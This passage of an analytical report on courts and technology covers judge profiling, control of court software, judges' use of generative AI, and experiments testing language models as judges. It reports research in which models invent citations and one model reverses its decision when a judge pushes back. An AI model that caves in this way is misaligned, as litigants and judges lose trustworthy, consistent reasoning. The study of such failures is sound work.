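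Measuring court performance is still necessary, because defendants also have a right to a trial within a reasonable time and managers need to know where cases are piling up. *Raport Sprawne i Stabilne Sady. Postulaty* (2025), by the Polish judges' association Iustitia, proposes a simpler system of court statistics based on what managers need, and more openness about both the performance data and the minister's supervision of courts.

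The Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE) advises the Council of Europe. In its Opinion 17 of 2014, included in its *Collection of Opinions Nos. 15 to 28*, the CCJE warned against evaluating judges by the percentage of their decisions that appeal courts overturn, unless the reversals clearly show that a judge lacks the necessary knowledge. Software makes these percentages easy to produce, so using them is now more tempting.

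### France's ban on profiling judges

Outsiders can also build profiles of judges if courts publish enough judgments. In 2016 a French lawyer and a machine learning engineer published an analysis of administrative judges' rulings on deportation orders. It appeared to show that some named judges rejected almost every appeal while others accepted many. In 2019 France made this kind of analysis of named judges a crime.

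Article 33 of France's justice reform law of 23 March 2019 forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of judges and registry staff with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their real or supposed professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. Courts can still publish judges' names, but they must remove a name if publishing it would endanger someone's safety or privacy. The ban also allows statistics about a whole court, as long as they don't single out its judges.

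France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban two days before the law was promulgated. It accepted that profiling could lead people to pressure judges, or to choose courts strategically in ways that would distort the justice system. It also found that the ban did not distinguish unjustifiably between litigants or upset the balance between the parties' rights.

If a website ranks a judge as the country's most lenient on immigration, she might receive threats or become stricter to get off the list. A company that knows one judge awards 30% less than her colleagues could try to bring its cases where she sits, and an opponent without the same data would not understand why.

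Profiles can also mislead. Two judges may apply the law identically, but if one hears mostly hopeless appeals, her rejection rate will be higher. Random allocation of cases makes the comparison fairer, but small samples remain a problem. A judge with a true rejection rate of 70% has about a 4% chance of rejecting 18 or more of 20 appeals. Among 1,000 such judges, around 35 would look extreme by chance.

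These weaknesses justify requiring better statistics, but not prison sentences. If judges in the same building treat similar asylum seekers very differently, the public has a strong interest in knowing. The ban has no exception for academic research. A French team that wanted to repeat the Dane County trial, in which one named commissioner heard most of the cases, would have to consider whether its results "evaluated" him.

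The ban also does little to restrain the people who run the courts' own systems. It restricts the reuse of published data, but a ministry or court president already has the internal records. Large law firms and insurers can remember how each judge ruled without a database. Journalists, researchers and ordinary litigants are the most likely to lose access.

A narrower law could punish people who harass individual judges or sell rankings of them, while allowing researchers to study judges under pseudonyms and publish how much their decisions differ. The public would learn whether outcomes depend on which judge hears a case, but not which judges to avoid. If the figures suggested misconduct, an independent disciplinary body could ask for the judge's name.

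### Who should run the courts' systems?

The European Network of Councils for the Judiciary (ENCJ) brings together the bodies that manage or protect the judiciary in European countries. Its provisional report on court technology, ENCJ (2026), separates three questions: how engineers build the system, who runs it from day to day, and who decides what it should do. It compares three kinds of control, to which the table adds a private vendor:

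| Who has control | Advantages | Dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Justice ministry | Direct access to public money; clear political responsibility | Interference, or the appearance of it; slow response to urgent needs of the courts |
| Judiciary | Independent operation; quick adaptation to what courts need | Difficulty getting money and technical staff |
| Independent institution | Stability; specialist skills | Needs a new legal framework; may become bureaucratic and isolated |
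| Private vendor | Ready-made products and expertise | Trade secrets; commercial interests; courts may be unable to leave |

The European Network of Councils for the Judiciary (ENCJ) prefers that the judiciary control court software where judges have the expertise, but accepts that national traditions differ. Whoever has control, the ENCJ wants councils for the judiciary to be able to veto the design and use of court applications and the reuse of judicial data. It also wants the judiciary to have a say in who becomes an administrator with access to the whole system, and to be able to read logs that nobody can erase.

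Those technical conditions may protect Horn more than who owns the server does. An administrator who can open a judge's drafts could learn the verdict before she announces it, and one who can edit the allocation settings could exclude her from the draw for a case. A permanent log won't stop either of them, but it gives a court evidence if somebody complains.

The CCJE's Magna Carta of Judges says that the judiciary must be involved in all decisions that affect how judges do their work, and that judges must not be subject to hierarchical pressure. Its Opinion 26 of 2023 applies these principles to technology, saying that judges should take part in designing, buying and overseeing the tools and must keep the power to decide. Popotas cites Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, who similarly wrote in 2025 that the judiciary must be responsible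 for adopting any innovation that could affect its decisions.

Giving the judiciary control of the software would not necessarily protect individual judges. A council or court president with full control could use alerts and statistics against a colleague as easily as a minister could. Councils are also not always independent of politicians. In December 2017, just before SLPS began, a law gave Poland's parliament the power to choose the judges who sit on the national council, so giving that council control of the system would have done little to keep politics out.

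Letting each judge choose her own AI tool is a poor alternative. Popotas warns that it could lead to unequal treatment and put confidential deliberations at risk, but notes that a secure common system needs considerable investment. Courts with little money may then depend on a vendor, no matter who is formally in charge. The contract should at least require the vendor to announce changes in advance, let the court test them and return to the previous version, and hand over the data in a usable form when the contract ends.

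Splitting the powers is probably safer than giving them all to one body. A ministry could pay for and host an allocation system, while a body of judges elected by their colleagues had to approve every change to the weights. If the ministry wanted to count a fraud case as 2 points instead of 3, it would have to publish the proposal and its reasons before the change affected any draw. Horn's lawyer could check the log for the weight that applied on the day the program chose Horn's judge.

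## What has generative AI done to judges' work?

Many judges already use AI tools that no ministry or court president chose for them. They mostly use language models to research the law and polish text. One large trial suggests that courts may close more cases when judges get both a tool and training. But judges have also signed orders containing precedents and quotations that AI invented, and the parties' lawyers usually found these errors afterwards.

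### How many judges use it?

In December 2025, researchers at Northwestern University, working with the New York City Bar Association, surveyed 502 randomly selected US federal judges. According to LawNext, a legal technology news site, 112 replied. Of those, 61.6% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one daily or weekly.

Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, followed by document review at 15.5%. Only 1.8%, about two judges, used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in a case. The same number of judges said they used it to "make decisions", and 4.5% used it to "inform decisions". The most popular tool was the AI research feature in the legal database Westlaw (38.4%), ahead of ChatGPT (28.6%).

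The survey's reported margin of error is about nine percentage points, but that doesn't account for the 390 judges who never answered. About 69 of the respondents had used AI. If none of the other 390 had, the share among all 502 would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but judges with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply, and judges who let a chatbot write their orders had good reason not to. The answers are also inconsistent. On one question 38.4% said they never used any of the listed tools, while on another 50.9% said they did not use AI in their work. The survey is good evidence that AI use is common in federal chambers, but it doesn't establish the exact share of judges who use it.

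Judges may also not know what their staff do with AI. They reported that others in their chambers used it for legal research about ten percentage points more often than they did, and several weren't sure. One judge described a law clerk who wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write its own version. Ten of the 11 cases the tool cited were fake. About a fifth of the judges formally banned AI in their chambers, and about a quarter had no official policy. *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (Thomsen, 2026) reports that 61.1% had not been offered training or didn't know whether they had.

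The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes how 22 volunteer judges tested nine AI assistants between December 2025 and March 2026. Most of the assistants did one narrow job, such as finding articles of the Civil Code, and the court barred judges from using them for the final drafting of judgments. Of the 19 judges who answered the last survey, 89% had used the assistants to revise text, 63% to translate and 53% for legal research. Most (84%) thought AI was compatible with a judge's role under a clear governance framework.

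The court had planned a control group but dropped it because the participants needed so much support. The pilot therefore shows what willing judges liked, but not whether their work got faster or better. The court also told judges not to enter personal information or confidential details of ongoing cases, because it could not guarantee that all processing would stay in Canada. That rule excluded one of the most promising uses, summarizing case files. Pavel Horn's judge could have had the AI polish her own writing, but not summarize his 900-page file.

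### The JudgeGPT trial

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and a large backlog of cases. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a randomised trial there with 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total, from 118 district courts. The researchers and the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains Pakistan's judges, built an assistant called JudgeGPT and gave it to some of the judges.

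JudgeGPT uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models and a library of 128,292 Pakistani judgments and 943 statutes, split into short passages. When a judge asks a question, a keyword search finds the ten passages that match it best. The program adds them to the question, and the model writes an answer with footnotes that open the original text. The developers included hidden instructions for the model to cite only the cases it receives. This should make invented precedents rarer, but the search can miss an important case that uses different words, and the model can still misdescribe a real one.

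The researchers assigned the judges at random to three groups. The last two columns show how much more each group used JudgeGPT than the control group, which had no access:

| | Judges | JudgeGPT | Training | Extra logins | Extra prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work | 56 | 212 |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | 10 | 25 |
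| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law | – | – |

The targeted course consisted of six evening lectures on Zoom over three weeks, with practical assignments. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting, and learned to check AI output for invented citations.

The researchers say targeted training had a fourfold effect on use. The effect looks larger in the table, but most judges with targeted training got the tool months before the general group, so they may have had more time to use it. Forty weeks after assignment, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts each, while those with general training had sent fewer than 50.

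In the follow-up survey, 55% of judges in the control group said they frequently used generative AI, presumably public chatbots. Access to JudgeGPT with targeted training raised the share of frequent users by about 13 percentage points, while access with general training had no clear effect. The trial therefore compares judges who had a specialised tool with judges who often used other generative AI tools.

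In nearly 60% of the prompts in JudgeGPT's chat logs, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, they had already decided the content and wanted help producing or editing the text. In another fifth, they delegated more important work, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order with little input from them. That is far more delegation than American judges reported in the Northwestern survey. The two countries' courts are very different, and the logs count prompts rather than judges, but the logs record actual use rather than what judges were willing to report.

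Targeted training led judges to use the tool more for improving text and writing summaries, and less for open legal questions, where the course had warned that hallucinations were especially likely.

### Did the courts close more cases?

Pakistan's court statistics cover districts, not individual judges, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who got JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024. They estimate that the median district's share, about 20%, led to 1,848 more resolved cases a year, 6.3% more than the average of about 29,200. They also calculate that each dollar spent on the tool saved the courts about $38.50, because resolving the extra cases would otherwise have required more judges.

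This estimate is weaker evidence than the results on use. The researchers assigned participants at random, but judges had volunteered for the programme, so chance alone did not decide which districts had many treated judges. A district with an energetic court president might have produced more volunteers and also closed more cases. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing each district with its own past and accounting for staffing, and they found little sign that the districts' trends already differed before the tool was introduced. But they had only one year of data from after its introduction.

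The size of the gain is also surprising, and the real gain is probably smaller than 6.3%. If a fifth of the judges accounted for the whole gain, each of them must have resolved about 32% more cases. Yet they sent only about five prompts a week on average and reported no significant change in their research hours or workload. A large effect is possible, because a single prompt that drafts a long order could save hours. Judges without the tool might also have benefited from their colleagues' use of it, but the researchers checked the control group for such benefits and found none.

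The estimate also doesn't measure the effect of JudgeGPT without targeted training, because the judges in the general group got the tool only in 2025, after the available statistics end. A court that buys a similar tool and skips the training can't assume it will get the same result.

### Did quality suffer?

Faster judgments don't help defendants if they contain more mistakes. Mehmood and colleagues first looked at appeals, which fell by about 0.15 per 1,000 resolved cases when the share of treated judges rose by 20 percentage points. That drop is less than 1% of the usual rate, and it is not statistically significant under the strictest corrections. The lack of a rise in appeals is mildly reassuring. But these appeals stay within the trial courts, and it will take several years to see how often higher courts reverse the decisions. Appeals also depend on the losing side noticing that something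 is wrong.

The researchers then examined about 4,000 judgments that the judges had submitted as part of the course. A GPT model compared pairs of judgments by the same judge, one from before the training and one from after, and picked the better one based on clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. It picked the later judgment in about 59% of pairs from the targeted group and 42% from the control group.

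Two Pakistani lawyers graded 90 pairs each to check the model. Their combined assessment agreed with the model's choice 70.6% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73.0%). The model could still favour text polished by another GPT model, which would benefit the judges who used JudgeGPT. The judges also supplied the judgments themselves, and may have chosen ones they were proud of.

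None of these measures would reliably catch an invented precedent. A grader who compares two judgments without the case files can't tell whether a witness said the words quoted, and a convincing fake citation could even make the reasoning look stronger. The main results include no count of false citations or misquoted evidence. Researchers could look up every case cited in a random sample of judgments from each group, and a program could do much of this using the library JudgeGPT already searches. Without that check, we can't tell from the trial whether JudgeGPT prevented the kind of error that has embarrassed courts elsewhere.

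### Errors in signed orders

In June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyers then told him that his opinion contained quotations that weren't in the cited cases and misstated the outcomes of some cases. Neals withdrew the opinion. In July another federal judge, Henry Wingate, temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools. The state's lawyers pointed out that his order named people who were not parties and misquoted the law. Wingate blamed clerical errors and replaced the order with a corrected one that reached the same result.

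The two judges gave a full explanation only after Chuck Grassley, the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked them whether AI had been involved. He published their letters in October 2025. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with the draft. Both said the documents had gone out before the usual checks.

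The parties got the faulty orders withdrawn, but they learned the cause from Senator Grassley's inquiry. He asked how the judges had prepared their orders and did not tell them how to decide, so his questions were a reasonable use of oversight. Still, a senator who questions judges about particular rulings can easily put pressure on them. Judicial independence would be safer if courts themselves had to explain such errors to the parties.

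Fake cases can also get into an order when nobody in the court uses AI. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia trial judge signed an order that the husband's lawyer had drafted. The order relied on two cases that did not exist, and the wife pointed this out on appeal. The Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500. It suspected that the lawyer had used generative AI.

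Courts can guard against invented citations by asking the parties for the full decisions they rely on. National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?* describes a British Columbia judge, David Masuhara, who has dealt with invented citations in several cases. He asks for the full decisions because a fake case usually consists of only a name and a citation. But a language model can invent the text of a decision too, so the judge or a clerk should still look it up in an official database.

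A much larger case is pending in Quebec. In March 2026 the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Superior Court judgment of more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case appeared to cite non-existent decisions. The defendants have appealed. They also accuse the judge of relying on testimony that nobody gave, according to the law professor Robert Diab, quoted in Charbonneau's *AI can’t be trusted for decision-making in the courtroom* (2026). Nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI. According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026), the episode added urgency to work on the guidelines that Quebec's courts issued in September.

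The defendants may not need to prove that the judge used AI. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision Against* (Lee, 2026), a Canadian lawyer's account of the possible grounds of appeal, starts from *Cojocaru*, in which a trial judge copied large parts of the plaintiffs' submissions almost word for word. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying does not automatically invalidate a judgment, and that the losing side must show that a reasonable person would conclude the judge did not consider the issues and decide them independently.

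Lee thinks that a judgment written with AI help would probably fail this test. That seems too broad, because a judge who decides the case, checks an AI draft against the file and rewrites it may well have thought for herself. The losing party has a simpler argument when the judgment relies on a fake precedent, because a judgment that rests on a nonexistent rule is wrong in law, whatever the source of the rule. Lee also points out that Quebec's judges have no duty to disclose that they used AI, so a false citation may be the only sign of it that the parties see.

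Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* reports that the Quebec Superior Court annulled a private arbitrator's award in a healthcare dispute for breaching procedural fairness, because the award relied exclusively on AI-hallucinated and irrelevant authorities. The court ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026). This is a stronger remedy than the Mississippi officials got, because their corrected order came from the same judge, who had already committed himself to a result.

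These cases can't show how often AI errors reach judgments, because they came to light only when someone had the means and a reason to check. CorMedix had a law firm, Mississippi had its attorney general's office, and the Quebec defendants had more than $120 million at stake. A tenant without a lawyer may never find out that the judgment that took her home relied on an invented precedent.

### May a judge leave the decision to AI?

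In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court considered how much of a judge's work may be given to a chatbot. The case concerned a child with autism whose family could not afford the fees for his treatment. In January 2023, Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, upheld a ruling that the health insurer must not charge them. He had asked ChatGPT whether autistic children were exempt from such fees, and he copied the questions and answers into his judgment.

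The Constitutional Court found no violation of due process, because Padilla had consulted ChatGPT only after reaching his decision and setting out his reasons. The court held that judges may use AI for support, but it may not replace them in reasoning about the law or the evidence. Judges must also be open about using it, check its output and protect personal data. The court told the body that administers Colombia's judiciary to issue guidelines.

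The distinction between support and replacement is sensible, but a court will struggle to apply it after the fact because little evidence remains of the order in which a judge thought, asked and wrote. The Wisconsin justices had a similar problem in *Loomis*, where they accepted the trial judge's assurance that COMPAS had made no difference to the sentence. Padilla published his exchange with ChatGPT, so the parties could see what he had asked, but the litigants before Neals and Wingate had no such record.

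An American court has considered whether a judge who leaves a decision entirely to AI can be sued. T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer who represented himself, sued the Nevada judge Mari Parlade over rulings in a family law case. He claimed that she had relied "wholly on artificial intelligence." He argued that a ruling made without human thought was not a judicial act, so the immunity that normally protects judges from lawsuits did not apply.

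The federal judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case on 12 August 2026. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made* (Berman, 2026) quotes her reasoning that judges keep their immunity even if they make mistakes or act maliciously, unless the act is not judicial or they clearly have no jurisdiction at all. To decide whether an act is judicial, courts ask whether it is a normal judicial function, took place in the judge's chambers, and concerned a case before the judge, and whether the dispute arose from dealings with the judge in an official role. Issuing a ruling in a pending case is plainly judicial under this test, which depends on the type of act, not on how the judge performed it.

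The ruling is not evidence that an American judge let AI decide a case. Berman notes that no fact in the decision supports the claim that Parlade used AI at all. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* points out that Navarro also did not decide whether such use would be lawful.

Immunity is the right rule here, even if the result sounds alarming. Without it, anyone who lost a case could sue the judge by alleging that a chatbot had written the ruling, and judges would repeatedly have to defend their private working methods. But immunity leaves litigants to rely mainly on an appeal, which is most useful when the judgment contains a visible mistake. If an AI system decided Horn's case, his trial would breach the Colombian standard, but he would probably never find out if the system wrote fluent reasons with genuine citations.

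A record of judges' prompts would help show when they delegated substantive work to AI. JudgeGPT already stores prompts, so the researchers could use them to check this. An appeal court could read the same kind of log in confidence if a party gave good reasons to suspect that the judge had not made the decision. But the log would also show a judge's doubts and first thoughts about a case, so a ministry, court president or supplier who could read it would have a new way to put pressure on her. It would be safest sealed with the case file, so that only the appeal court could open it.

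## Would a language model decide cases as judges do?

A judge who signs every decision herself can still take on a language model's leanings by reading its memo or draft before writing her own. The British government has announced AI legal assistants for Crown Court judges, according to Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*. Oisin Suttle, a law professor at Maynooth University, told the site that a model that only does "research and case analysis" still shapes the decisions people make. To identify those leanings, researchers have given language models cases that they or others had already given to real judges.

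### A war crimes appeal

In 2016 Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal based on a real case from the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. A general had supplied an army that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether he could be guilty of aiding the crimes without directing his help specifically at them. Half the judges received a precedent that supported the conviction, and the other half one that supported reversing it. The researchers also made the defendant either a remorseful Croat who had joined a reconciliation commission or a Serb who mocked the tribunal.

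In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, each of the four versions of the same appeal 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences that Posner and Saran report. The students are law students whom Spamann and Klöhn tested later.

| Precedent | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
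| Supports conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Supports conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Supports reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Supports reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o upheld 98% of convictions when precedent supported them and 76% when it didn't. The defendant's character made no significant difference. The judges upheld 93% of convictions when the defendant was unsympathetic and 56% when he was sympathetic. Precedent had no significant effect on their decisions.

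Most of the contrast comes from the first row. In the other three, GPT-4o and the judges differed by 3 to 16 percentage points. With 31 judges spread over four versions, a few different votes would have changed the results. The precedents were persuasive, not binding, so a judge could lawfully depart from them. The two defendants differed in nationality as well as remorse, so the apparent sympathy could partly be prejudice.

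No judge mentioned sympathy in the written reasons. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its opinions, while the judges did so in 61% of theirs. Three judges gave reasons that supported the opposite of their decision. GPT-4o never did this, though the judges had only an hour.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that real judges respond to sympathy, it stopped following precedent, but sympathy still had no effect on its decisions. When they asked it to predict the votes of 25 federal judges, it predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold the conviction in every version of the case. It predicted that fictional judges with different philosophies would disagree about the case, but when told to adopt each philosophy, it upheld the conviction every time.

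Only one prompt, which asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar, produced a sympathy effect. Posner and Saran count this as more human-like behaviour. But by their own description, GPT-4o was more likely to endorse the conviction of the *sympathetic* defendant, the opposite of what the judges did.

Posner and Saran also ran the test on other models, and 12 of the 14 reruns came out closer to the students than to the judges. Some of these were still far from the students. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, differed from them by 33 points on average and from the judges by about 60. Llama 4 Scout (April 2025) did show a sympathy effect, as did GPT-4.1 (also April 2025) at one of two randomness settings. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o missed the cues because it worked partly from summaries. That seems unlikely, since the cues were in the agreed facts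 and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

War crimes appeals are rare, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, turned to a more ordinary dispute and repeated an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 federal judges. In the case, a woman is badly injured in a friend's car, and a court values her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

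If the court sits in Wyoming, it must follow a rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. If it sits in South Dakota, it must follow a standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to mean the state where both people lived at the time. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, decided the case 200 times. These are the decisions that matched the experimenters' answer:

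| | Judges | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming rule | 10 of 13 (77%) | 100 of 100 |
| South Dakota standard, pointing to no cap | 16 of 25 (64%) | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota standard, pointing to the cap | 6 of 23 (26%) | 50 of 50 |
| Total | 32 of 61 (52%) | 200 of 200 |

In the headline comparison, the model scored 100% and the judges 52%, but most of the judges were in the South Dakota group, where the right answer is least certain. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard allows only one answer. The judges who applied the clear rule did much better, but there were only 13 of them, too few to estimate how much better.

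Some of the judges made mistakes. Of the 17 who avoided the cap in the third row, nine wrote that the two people lived in different states, overlooking that the driver moved away only after the accident. Others may have thought it unjust to leave a disfigured woman with a third of her damages, but this is a guess, because none of the 17 mentioned the cap. The judges showed no clear preference for the more likeable party, so the sympathy effect from the war crimes case did not reappear.

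Posner and Saran read GPT-5's opinions and found no invented law and no logical errors, but GPT-5 had the full text of every case and statute the parties cited, so it didn't have to find the law itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a harder test, the qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement appeal body. The models tested, including GPT-4.1, cited provisions that did not exist, and their legal reasoning was right less than 40% of the time.

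GPT-4o followed the law in 90% of the car accident runs. When it erred, it often made the same mistake as the judges about where people lived. In a third of the wrong opinions that Posner and Saran examined, it cited Nebraska's lack of a cap. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always chose the state where both people lived, even when the Wyoming rule required otherwise. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score. Newer models, at least those built to reason step by step, seem to be getting more reliable at this kind of task.

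### More lawful, or less wise?

These experiments measure what legal theorists call formalism and realism. Formalism is the view that judges decide, and should decide, by applying legal rules to the facts. Legal realism, which developed in the United States in the early twentieth century, holds that judges also respond to policy, morality and their own psychology, whatever reasons they give in their opinions. Many realists think this improves the law, because rules are incomplete and sometimes produce results that nobody wants.

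A formalist would say the models did what judges promise to do. Pavel Horn is entitled to a ruling that doesn't depend on whether the judge likes him. If her dislike of him affects the ruling and she leaves it out of her reasons, he has nothing to appeal against.

Posner and Saran lean toward the opposite view. They argue that the models decided like students, and that since nobody thinks students are better judges than professionals, the models must be worse judges too. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said in a 2026 lecture that models learn the "official story" of judging from published opinions, without the experience and institutional pressures behind real decisions. He said he wants a human to "flip the coin" in close cases.

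A model that resembles students in how closely it follows precedent doesn't necessarily lack a judge's other skills. Students may be better than judges at following precedent and much worse at assessing a witness or running a trial. It is also hard to call the judges' departures from precedent wise, because nine of the judges had got an address wrong.

But the experiments can't support the formalist's conclusion either. Each used a single invented or adapted dispute, with agreed facts and no witnesses. Horn's trial may depend on whether a security guard recognised him, and neither experiment tested that kind of question. The law also often requires judges to use discretion. Remorse was supposed to be irrelevant to the war crimes appeal, but it may be a proper reason for leniency at Horn's sentencing. If so, a model that ignored it would be misapplying the law. The results support a narrower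 conclusion, that when the law gives a clear answer, a recent model will usually find it if the court supplies the facts and the relevant law.

### How easily do arguments sway a model?

Many appeals have no clear answer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, chose 15 such appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, where the judges had disagreed. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty set-ups acted as judges. Some used the same model with different amounts of time to reason, and three of the four advocate models also served as judges. Each judge received the facts and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates.

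The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random. If only the merits mattered, each advocate would therefore win about half the time. They measured persuadability as the distance from that even split:

persuadability = |wins of one advocate − wins of the other| / (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate beats another 75 to 25, persuadability is the difference, 50, divided by 200, or 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won roughly 58% to 70% of the time. For the largest commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro (all from late 2025), the stronger advocate won about 60% to 63% of the time. One DeepSeek model from 2025 ruled for the strongest advocate over the weakest in more than 90% of cases.

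Even 60% is a large effect. Suppose a court hears 100 disputes twice, and the two sides swap lawyers for the second hearing. At 60%, the better lawyer wins 120 of the 200 hearings. If the same party won both hearings of every dispute, the better lawyer would win exactly 100. The extra 20 wins can only come from disputes that the better lawyer won for both sides, so the choice of lawyer decided at least 20 of the 100 disputes.

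Reversing the order of the arguments also changed the winner in some of Suttle and Lillis's trials: 11% with Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), between 14% and 18% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and 58% with GPT-5-nano (2025) on its lowest reasoning setting. Some models consistently favoured one position in the order. Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) chose the party it read first only 41% of the time. In a criminal court where the prosecution's brief always comes first, that tendency would favour defendants, while a preference for the first brief would put them at a disadvantage.

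GPT-5-nano on that setting also had the lowest persuadability score, because it often failed to distinguish good arguments from bad ones. A court that bought the least persuadable model might therefore get nearly random decisions.

If Horn's judge answers a draft with "but the prosecutor says...", a model may change its decision because she pushed back. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the opposite result in 11% or 18% of trials, depending on its reasoning setting, when it was given only the argument against its earlier decision. When researchers first showed it that decision and then made the same argument in reply, it changed sides in 55% or 66%. GPT-5.1 did not show this effect.

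Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges, and they say there is no correct amount of persuadability, so their evidence does not show that the AI judges were "too persuadable", as *Legal Futures* called them. Judges are supposed to listen to arguments, especially in cases this close. But the AI judges do seem to respond to something that lawyers don't. They consistently found GPT-4o the weakest advocate, while neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. This comparison is uncertain, because the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

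Suttle told Legal Futures that the more persuadable a judge is, human or artificial, the bigger the advantage for whoever can pay for the best advocates. Equality of arms doesn't guarantee Horn a lawyer as good as the prosecutor. But if his judge relies on a model's recommendation, he could lose because his overworked lawyer wrote a less persuasive brief, and an appeal court would see only a well-reasoned memo. Cheap AI might also narrow the gap, since the strong advocates in this experiment were commercial models that a legal aid lawyer could use.

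A court could run every request twice, with the arguments in both orders, and tell the judge when the answers differ. This would help detect when the order of the arguments affects the answer, but it would not reveal the effect of a better brief.

### Other tests of consistency and bias

Models can also give different answers to the same question. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models from late 2024 on 500 disputes from split US appeals, asking each model about each dispute 20 times on the settings that should have made its answers most consistent. Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in them. The answers differed only in the weight given to each argument. A Virginia judge lost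 his job for settling a custody dispute by tossing a coin. A litigant could also lose by chance when a model decides the case, but would be given sensible reasons for the result.

Research on bias is more scattered. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models simulate jurors in 432,000 decisions. Emotional statements by defendants could backfire, apparently because the simulated jurors treated them as signs of guilt or inconsistency. The political ideology Wu assigned to a juror strongly affected the verdict's severity. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested whether a victim's virtue or a person's prestige sways a model. The models did modestly better than people on some biases, but they varied so much from each other and from run to run that the researchers advise against using them in court for now. Claude Sonnet 4 (May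 2025) sometimes refused to answer.

These results suggest that factors other than the law can influence a language model's decisions. GPT-5 got its perfect score on a dispute with a clear answer. On harder questions, or when the prompt tells it to play a character, a model's answers can vary as much as a person's.

### When many judges use one model

If every judge in a country used the same assistant, defendants with similar cases would probably get more similar treatment. Horn's chances of release would depend less on which judge the allocation software picked, and a burglary case in a small town would get the same quality of legal research as one in the capital. This would matter a lot, given how much the 61 judges disagreed about a car accident.

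Judges who rely on the same model would also make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 judges each have a 10% chance of misreading a new bail rule. About ten get it wrong, the others contradict them, and an appeal court notices the conflict. If all 100 rely on a model that misreads the rule, the appeal court sees no conflict, and after a year the mistake looks like settled practice.

Buying models from several suppliers may not help much, because different models can give similar answers. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 each agreed with the real court only slightly more than half the time. If their disagreements with the court had been independent, the two models would have agreed with each other on about 50% of the questions, but they agreed on 79%. The researchers suggest that the models had learned from similar texts, or that the AI-written case summaries favoured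 one side. The second possibility is also a concern for courts, because a judge and her assistant may both work from the same AI summary.

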